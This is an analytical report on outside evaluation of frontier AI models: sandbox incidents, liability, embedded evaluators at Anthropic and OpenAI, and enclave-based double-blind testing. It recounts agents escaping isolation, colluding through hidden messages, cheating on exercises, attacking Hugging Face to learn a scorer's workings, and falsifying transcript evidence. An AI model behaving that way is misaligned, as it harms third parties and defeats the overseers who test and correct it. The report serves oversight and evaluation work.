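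Hurel and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit. They distinguish deliberate attacks and human error from misbehaviour by the model, and concentrate on what people do. Among their measures, a security assessment of Irregular might still have found the open connection, and prompt review of the session logs might have revealed the attack. But the technical measures assume that the developer controls the environment, whereas Irregular had built this one. A developer who followed the matrix closely would have put most of its effort into protecting the model from outsiders. Adding a column for harm the model does to third parties, with a high rating for network access when the filters are off, would correct this.

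### Limits on outsiders or limits on tests

There is good evidence that outside tests need tighter control. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by the same partner. When Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from its own tests and training, it found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also admits that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Few organisations can run advanced hacking tests, so one contractor's mistake affected models from at least three developers.

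Yet the attack on Hugging Face, which outside evaluators later investigated, came from a test that OpenAI ran itself. OpenAI says it used a highly isolated environment in which the models could do little more than install software through an internal service. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Models in Irregular's sandbox didn't need to break out because it had an open connection. OpenAI's isolation was much stronger but also failed. Anthropic found faults in its own sandboxes too, and its models had used some of these faults, but without compromising any outside system.

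Barring outside testers would therefore not have prevented one of the summer's most serious incidents. The attacks happened when capable agents worked without filters on tasks that rewarded persistence, and nobody was ready to stop them. Rules for those conditions should apply to whoever runs the test. Anthropic says it follows its new practices internally.

Other limits on evaluators would do little good. Giving Irregular fewer days would have left it less time to check the sandbox. Hiding the models' reasoning would have removed much of the evidence about what they believed. Hurel and colleagues similarly argue for protections that fit each risk rather than blanket restrictions.

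The stricter conditions will also be expensive. A small non-profit may be unable to afford hardened sandboxes and live monitors, and if it drops out, developers will depend even more on the few remaining contractors. Developers could lower the cost by lending evaluators a sandbox, but any fault in it would also affect the evaluator's tests, much as the fault in Irregular's sandbox affected several developers.

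### Who should pay for the damage

Hurel and colleagues include liability waivers for good-faith research among their contractual measures. A waiver can settle liability between a developer and an evaluator, but it cannot bind the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted, because that company never agreed to the test.

To sue under American computer-fraud law, victims would probably have to show that someone intended the intrusion, which is difficult when the testers thought the connection was closed. Victims seem to have a better chance if they claim that the testers were careless, especially for later incidents. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler said that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic show that the risk "is no longer hypothetical", so a company that leaves a connection open now will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

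The division of blame depends partly on which of Anthropic's explanations is right. If the incidents were mainly operational failures, much of the responsibility lies with whoever left the connection open. If Mythos 5 also disregarded strong evidence that it was doing harm, Anthropic shares more of the blame, because it trained the model. A developer has a financial reason to prefer the first explanation, which makes Anthropic's later account more credible. In July, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this was not an offer of compensation.

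Splitting the cost of damage equally between the developer and the evaluator could make tests less safe. Suppose that checking a sandbox costs $600, and that without the check one evaluation in 1,000 causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $1,000 per evaluation, so the check is worth doing. But each party would save only $500 on average by preventing the damage, so neither has a financial reason to spend $600 on the check. A contract can solve this by naming who must do the check and making that party pay for all the damage if it doesn't.

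The simplest rule for the victim would be that the developer pays first, then recovers money from the evaluator if the evaluator broke an agreed condition. The developer chose to supply the model without filters and usually has more money, and a victim cannot work out who configured the sandbox. The main objection is that developers might then work only with large contractors that could repay them. Insurance would help, as would a limit on what a small evaluator can owe the developer. UK AISI's case is different because the institute itself decided to open the connection and disable the filters. If the malicious code had got through, the British government should have paid at least a large share.

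None of these rules helps victims who do not know that anything happened. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two that Anthropic had reached had not detected the intrusion, and it was still trying to contact the third. Nobody discovered the January incident until August. Whoever pays for the damage, developers and evaluators should also be required to search their logs promptly and tell the people affected.

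## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices to find out what the agents had done. They worked there for six days in all. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies for much longer and see much more. By mid-October six people from METR had desks at Anthropic, and in November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations.

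### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describe their work on the case. OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. It invited them back on 5 August to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data, and again on 15 August to give them a fuller set of transcripts, because they had pointed out gaps. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running AI models.

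The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, each built around a particular flaw in a program. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in the service they used to install software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. They then mistakenly identified a risk that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring program worked.

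Much of the evidence for that motive comes from about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, which Hugging Face could not have seen. But three people working ten hours a day for six days have only about eight minutes per transcript, and every transcript was extremely long. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Agents had also falsified some of the evidence by making one command look like another in roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, though only on a small scale.

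The extra visits corrected at least one mistake. The word "PHASEONE" appeared throughout the messages, and the team had thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the cheating. The team might have published the wrong interpretation if OpenAI had kept to the original two days.

The scope was narrow. OpenAI set the dates, and the team had seven questions to answer, none of which covered earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's response. Readers can learn much about how the agents cooperated, but not whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner or whether its repairs will work.

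OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the visit. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They admit that while drafting it they knew a report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their substantive claims. Few evaluators disclose this kind of pressure, and the admission makes the factual findings easier to trust. It also means that the report's mild tone is not evidence that OpenAI had done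 little wrong.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quotes him as saying they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow, and offered evaluators "employee-like access".

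Neither phrase has a fixed meaning. A new employee in the sales department and the head of safety research are both employees, but they can open very different files. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, published an open letter that tried to pin the promise down. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

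1. Evaluators are independent. No developer owns or governs them, they have no other significant business with the developer, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the developer's board, and they publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
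4. The developer cannot retaliate against them for unflattering conclusions, for example by suing them, and their funding is secure even if the findings are bad.
5. Their access matches that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. It includes candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

More than 200 researchers had signed by mid-October, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. People from METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed, in a personal capacity. Their organisations stood to gain from better terms, but these signatories also knew from experience which terms had caused trouble.

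The third and fifth conditions are hard to satisfy together. Evaluators with black-box access to a public model can publish nearly everything they learn, because they have seen no secrets. Those who can read training code and internal messages may find the cause of a fault, but most of the evidence will be material the developer wants to keep from competitors. The letter addresses this by limiting the reasons for redactions and how long they last.

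### Negotiations over what evaluators could publish

Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reports that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications in contract negotiations. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. According to one source, Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

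Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators until the two sides had a working relationship. OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

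Even if the denials are true, a developer could still have a good deal of control over what an evaluator publishes. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything the evaluator learned on the premises, the developer can redact almost any finding, even without a right to approve the report.

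A company observer at a staff interview could damage an evaluation as much as a strict contract could, since an engineer is unlikely to criticise a manager's decision with a colleague present. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals, calling for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may criticise them in public. The third tier provides employee-like access and similar publication rights, and METR is the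 only organisation in it.

METR's six staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The METR staff do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. The open letter also allows companies to withhold customer data. It does not mention legal advice, but few companies would show that to outsiders, since doing so can weaken their legal right to keep it secret.

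Architecture is the exception most likely to matter. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong reason, after internal approval. Suppose METR wants to know whether a model's written reasoning shows what the model is really planning. The answer may depend on how much the model can work out internally before it writes anything, which depends partly on its design. METR would then have to ask Anthropic for the design details it needs to check Anthropic's claim.

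The team also works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets without forcing METR to give up other clients or subjects, but it can limit what the team learns. When METR assessed four companies together in early 2026, it could look for the same weakness in each. A team that cannot talk freely to colleagues studying another developer may not realise that both companies have made the same mistake.

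Anthropic's publication terms are better than any OpenAI had previously offered METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it cannot veto a report and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted content. For example, if Anthropic removed the number of times a model had evaded a monitor, METR could write that the number was essential and that Anthropic had no good reason to remove it. Readers would then know to distrust a reassuring summary, even without seeing the number.

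Narrow categories of redaction can still cover a lot of text. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's report on Anthropic's pace of development. It has not said when redactions expire, although many trade secrets in this field lose their value within a year or two.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot remove them. METR is at Anthropic at the company's invitation, and no publicly known rule or agreement prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement after a bad report.

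Some evidence suggests that Anthropic would tolerate a critical outside evaluator. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the lack of detail in the questions. Five months later, METR received the highest level of access. Anthropic would probably have chosen a different evaluator if it had wanted a compliant one, but a single case is weak evidence of how it would react to a finding that threatened a major release.

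### SecureBio and Accenture

SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of the previous chapter on chemical and biological weapons and is now reviewing the one in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

Starting this way is defensible, because a report on biological weapons could reveal dangerous details and a company may reasonably want to see how a partner handles small secrets before sharing large ones. But a trial period also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable. If SecureBio found that Anthropic had made a serious error in the August report, it would need Anthropic's permission to say so, shortly before Anthropic decided whether to promote it. Anthropic could remove much of this pressure by limiting its right of approval to dangerous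 details and trade secrets, as it does with METR.

The consulting firm Accenture raises a different problem because it is a business partner of Anthropic and helps its own clients adopt Claude. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. The open letter permits evaluators to charge a fee that does not depend on their findings, but rules out other significant business with the developer. Under Anthropic's own requirements, as Clubic summarises them, an evaluator should hold no stake in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

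The partnership could influence Faculty far more than the fee. Suppose the evaluation pays $2 million and the partnership brings in $100 million a year. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the partnership by five percentage points, it would cost Accenture an average of $5 million a year. Even if Anthropic never complained, Accenture would find it harder to sell products built on Claude after its own evaluators had called Claude unsafe.

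In Accenture's defence, it is large enough to survive the loss of one partner, whereas a small non-profit might depend on a single developer for access to models. Accounting firms faced the same conflict when they sold consulting to companies whose books they audited, and many countries responded by restricting firms from doing both for the same client instead of relying on the auditors' integrity. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, "so independence and transparency are critical". Anthropic and Faculty were still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report it. Until they publish those terms, Faculty's findings will be less useful to outsiders than to Anthropic's engineers, who can check them.

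### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

In early October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had helped with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, had publicly supported a petition to slow the development of AI.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had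 told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denies ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property and calls the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that. In a longer statement, it referred to "a significant breach of trust" that the researchers' letter had not mentioned, and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

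Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not said what the breach was, and employers often keep such details private for legal reasons. The researchers have been more specific, but they can only report what the company told them. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because an employee whose job is to explain an incident to investigators handles confidential information every day and could break a rule without meaning any harm.

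The dismissals could weaken embedded evaluation whichever account is true. Suppose ten employees know that someone switched off an important monitor for a week, and each has a 20% chance of telling an embedded evaluator. If they decide independently, the chance that the evaluator hears about it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If fear for their jobs reduces each employee's chance of telling the evaluator to 2%, the evaluator's chance of hearing falls to about 18%. The evaluator would then be much less likely to learn where to look, even with the same access to files and models.

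The researchers made a similar point in their letter to OpenAI's board members and three of its oversight and advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The letter says former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that had previously been integral to the job, and asks for clear internal procedures for working with outside experts. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors.

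A written rule on what employees may tell evaluators would help both sides. Anthropic's rule, which lets staff treat METR's team like colleagues except on three subjects, is simple enough for an engineer to remember during a conversation. The open letter's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its contracts on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked them to its commitments under the White House accord.

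| Evaluator | Subject | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Two reports, after redaction |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only, after redaction |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring to follow | Undisclosed | After redaction; other terms undisclosed |
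| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Undisclosed | Findings as the work progresses, after redaction |

The first two periods are longer than the tests before OpenAI's earlier releases. Transluce's six weeks contain 30 weekdays, though they will include Christmas and New Year, and the four-month period contains more than 80. By comparison, SecureBio had six weekdays to test GPT-5.5.

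*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plan for Apollo Research's team of six. The team will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The last claim deserves the most attention because the second and third depend on it. If a model can plan a subversive act undetected, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence for those two claims.

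In the first stage, Apollo Research will have access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and researchers who can explain them. OpenAI can withhold information for technical reasons, for security or to protect its intellectual property.

METR will study a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's, including access to infrastructure and code, and specifically the training code.

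Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Those researchers are also the main audience for its findings, so Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of a later sale gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Its work may well make models safer, but outsiders should treat it as expert help for the developer and look to the other three for an independent assessment.

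### What OpenAI's employees can tell evaluators

OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo Research may interview. If someone else approaches Apollo Research, it must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it did not select.

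Apollo Research also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or the team can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo Research could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it has no access to those records, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, the team may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

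A signed attestation from the company is better evidence than an engineer's casual remark, since engineers misremember things, and it makes the company responsible if the statement proves false. But it also gives OpenAI a say over the facts that are hardest to find in files. OpenAI has legal reasons to be cautious too, since California sued it in the same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, and a formal admission could be used in court.

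A request for attestation may also identify the source. If only three people on the approved list knew about the monitor, OpenAI could easily guess who had talked. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking for a whole month of monitoring records, so that the request does not point to one remark. OpenAI could reduce it further by promising in writing not to investigate who spoke to an assessor.

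### Redactions, disputes and cooling-off periods

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any pilot's terms. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts from past runs. The team can ask for more, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

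Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this wording is much broader than Anthropic's list of fixed categories. Transluce may say if the redactions significantly affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's agreement adds a useful limit by preventing OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but OpenAI can still request the removal of confidential evidence behind that finding.

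Transluce also cannot publish any results about internal-only models, which are the models outsiders know least about. If OpenAI's tests missed deception in an unreleased model but caught it in every public one, Transluce could publicly report only the successes.

The full report goes outside management to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce first takes disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though it can also go directly to the committee. The committee can put pressure on managers who know more than the public does, but it is part of the organisation being assessed, and no outside arbitrator can overrule OpenAI.

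Transluce's published terms do not mention a cooling-off period, which would bar an evaluator from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced one for their other evaluators. A cooling-off period would protect secrets, but it would also reduce how many assessments the few people qualified for this work could do. If an evaluator spent four months at one developer and then had to wait six months before joining another, each assessment would take up ten months of that person's time, so the same number of assessments would need two and a half times as many people. The ban that Reuters described, on working at two developers at the same time, would reduce capacity much less. Separating teams, as METR does for Anthropic, reduces it even less, provided that the companies trust the separation.

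### Both companies against the five conditions

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR takes no payment. Accenture is also a business partner, and its detailed terms are undisclosed. | METR and Transluce take no payment. Payment to Apollo Research and Goodfire is undisclosed. |
| Several viewpoints | METR covers loss of control and SecureBio covers biological and chemical weapons, but only METR has deep access. | Four organisations, all working on alignment and safeguards. |
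| Transparency | METR publishes without approval and can criticise redactions. SecureBio needs approval. Any time limit on redactions is undisclosed. | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain the effect of redactions. Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models. Any time limit on redactions is undisclosed. |
| Protection from retaliation | Undisclosed. | Transluce can complain to a board committee. Protection from lawsuits or loss of funding is undisclosed. |
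| Access like a senior employee's | Close to it for METR, except for model architecture. Narrower for SecureBio. | No. Access is limited to selected models, records and staff. |

Anthropic comes closer to the letter, but only in its arrangement with METR. OpenAI has brought in more organisations at once, and Transluce has been unusually open about its terms. The companies have disclosed almost nothing about retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can punish a critic without suing, by choosing a different evaluator the next year. A contract that guaranteed a second assessment whatever the first one found would give evaluators some protection and place little burden on an honest developer.

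### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Several researchers think it does not. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system its staff use every day. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms.

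Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, said embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators over time.

The critics are right about the level of access, which Transluce itself says is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The lack of standards is a weak excuse for this, because Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, and the open letter had described what evaluators wanted a month before that.

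It is less clear whether the limits will undermine the pilots. Transluce can probably judge the quality of a set of tests without reading Slack, and a narrow task is easier to finish in six weeks. Broad access matters more for finding problems that nobody has thought to put on the list. An evaluator who can read ordinary staff conversations might notice complaints that a monitor raises too many false alarms, and then ask whether anyone still looks at it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as voluntary work with credible partners but insists that they fall short of the pledge.

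Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo Research's four-month pilot cannot end before mid-March. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will publish its requests for access and OpenAI's answers, so readers can check whether the relationship has deepened as OpenAI promised.

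## Technical systems that protect both the model and the test

Embedded evaluators work on the developer's computers, so the developer can find out what they ask its models. Evaluators often have good reason to keep their questions secret. The developer could train on them, by accident or on purpose, and some questions about weapons are classified or too dangerous to share. But developers rarely hand over a model, because anyone who copies its weights has the whole product. Since 2024, companies and government institutes have tried out hardware that runs a test while hiding the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

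### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. In the other direction, P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs to know. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem when both pairs of sets overlap:

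P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Activations are an example of the first overlap, since evaluators want to study them and developers fear that they reveal too much. The second arises because a developer may need to check that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The easiest way is to watch the test, which reveals the questions, even though the developer doesn't need to read them to have its model tested.

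Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger with the Volkswagen scandal. Some of the company's cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. AI developers would not need such software, because they usually know when a test is taking place and control the system throughout.

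Questions also leak when no one plans to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on benchmark questions. Fearing such leaks, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

### One test inside an enclave

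A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Suppose a government institute has 1,000 secret questions about biological weapons, a company has an unreleased model, and the two rent a machine from a cloud provider. The steps below follow the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, which uses PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined.

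1. The company and the institute agree on the test and on who will receive which results. The company can supply a mock model, which accepts and returns data in the same format, so that the institute can write its test program without the real one. The institute has to trust that the model it eventually tests is the one the company means to release.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege. The processor creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory, so a cloud employee who copied the memory would get only scrambled data. Both sides have to trust that the processor's manufacturer has protected the secret numbers built into the chip and is not colluding with the cloud provider.
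3. The processor computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each layer of software it has loaded, and signs the list. Engineers call this attestation. Each side compares the fingerprints with those of the software it expects, which it can ideally build from public source code. If they differ, it sends nothing. Both sides still have to trust the manufacturer's own firmware, because outsiders cannot rebuild it.
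4. Each side sends its files through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. This step requires no new trust if the attestation was sound.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. Either side can black out trade secrets if PySyft's companion software confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data anywhere. Each side has to trust its reviewers and the list.
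6. The program runs, releases the agreed results and deletes the rest. Each side has to trust that the results reveal no more than it intended.

The risk in the last step depends on what the results contain. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, which is about 10 bits of information. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, contains 32 billion bits, so nobody could smuggle it out in a score. Full answers contain much more information, but evaluators need them so that people can check the automated judge.

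The first step needs a further safeguard, because an enclave can prove which model it ran but not that customers will get the same one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing the tested model's fingerprint with its score and running the public service in enclaves too, so that a customer's computer could check that each answer came from the tested model. Microsoft Azure already runs a language model in an enclave and publishes which versions of the model and its standing instructions it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). But any update to the model changes its fingerprint, so a company that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat the test each time.

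Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, for example by inferring secrets from side effects of a computation. Manufacturers can fix the flaws that allow these attacks, and attestation lets users refuse a processor with outdated firmware, but a fix does not help a developer whose weights have already been stolen.

### The pilots so far

| Year and participants | Model | Test | Hardware | Measured speed |
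|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: OpenMined, UK AISI, Anthropic | GPT-2 | Five items from a public biology dataset | One type of GPU enclave, Nvidia's H100 | 28 min 3 s in all; 1 min 11 s to transfer files and run |
| 2025: University of Cambridge | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Amazon enclave without a GPU | 1.84 tokens per second |
| 2026: Google, AVERI, MLCommons | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Unreleased prompts on weapons, hacking, hate speech and other harms | One H100 | Not reported |
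| 2026: Google, Singapore's institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Private prompts on harmful content in Singapore | H100 enclave on Google's cloud | Not reported |

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot, which used public files as stand-ins for secret ones. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Anthropic could read the test code but not the dataset. The British institute could see the model's architecture but not its weights. Even with everyone on the same call, the participants took nearly 27 minutes to agree to test an obsolete model on five items.

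Google was the first developer to run a published test of this kind on one of its own secret models. For the first of its two pilots, it worked with AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, and MLCommons, which develops benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then judged. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

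That is probably true, but AVERI had to rely on Google for part of the proof. Google's engineers found it too much work to rebuild the model's software from open-source parts, so AVERI could not inspect or restrict all of the code. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not exactly rebuild the operating system from its source. Google's services signed and verified the attestation, whereas in 2024 Microsoft and Nvidia had verified it, and neither owned the model or the test. An enclave normally protects both sides from a cloud provider that has no stake in the test. Here Google owned both the model and the cloud, and had written code that nobody else could inspect. The pilot is therefore better evidence that enclaves prevent accidental leaks than that they would stop a developer determined to cheat.

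No published pilot has handled a current frontier model. Google calls Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "frontier class", but Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview to 17 June 2025, more than a year before the announcement. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, not Flash-Lite, as the strongest model in the family.

The American institute, CAISI, may help fill this gap. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research with OpenMined on tests whose models, data or questions must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement does not name a model.

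### Speed, cost and size

The Cambridge prototype was very slow because it ran on ordinary processors. A 500-token answer would have taken about four and a half minutes, compared with two and a half seconds on the GPU that Schnabl and colleagues used as a baseline. They report that an enclave costs 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors, which cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU. The enclave is therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12.

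The prototype also needed a compressed model to save memory. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full model scored 58.9%, though the two also differed in how much text they could process at once. The system can certify that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but that certification does not make the copy's score valid for the original.

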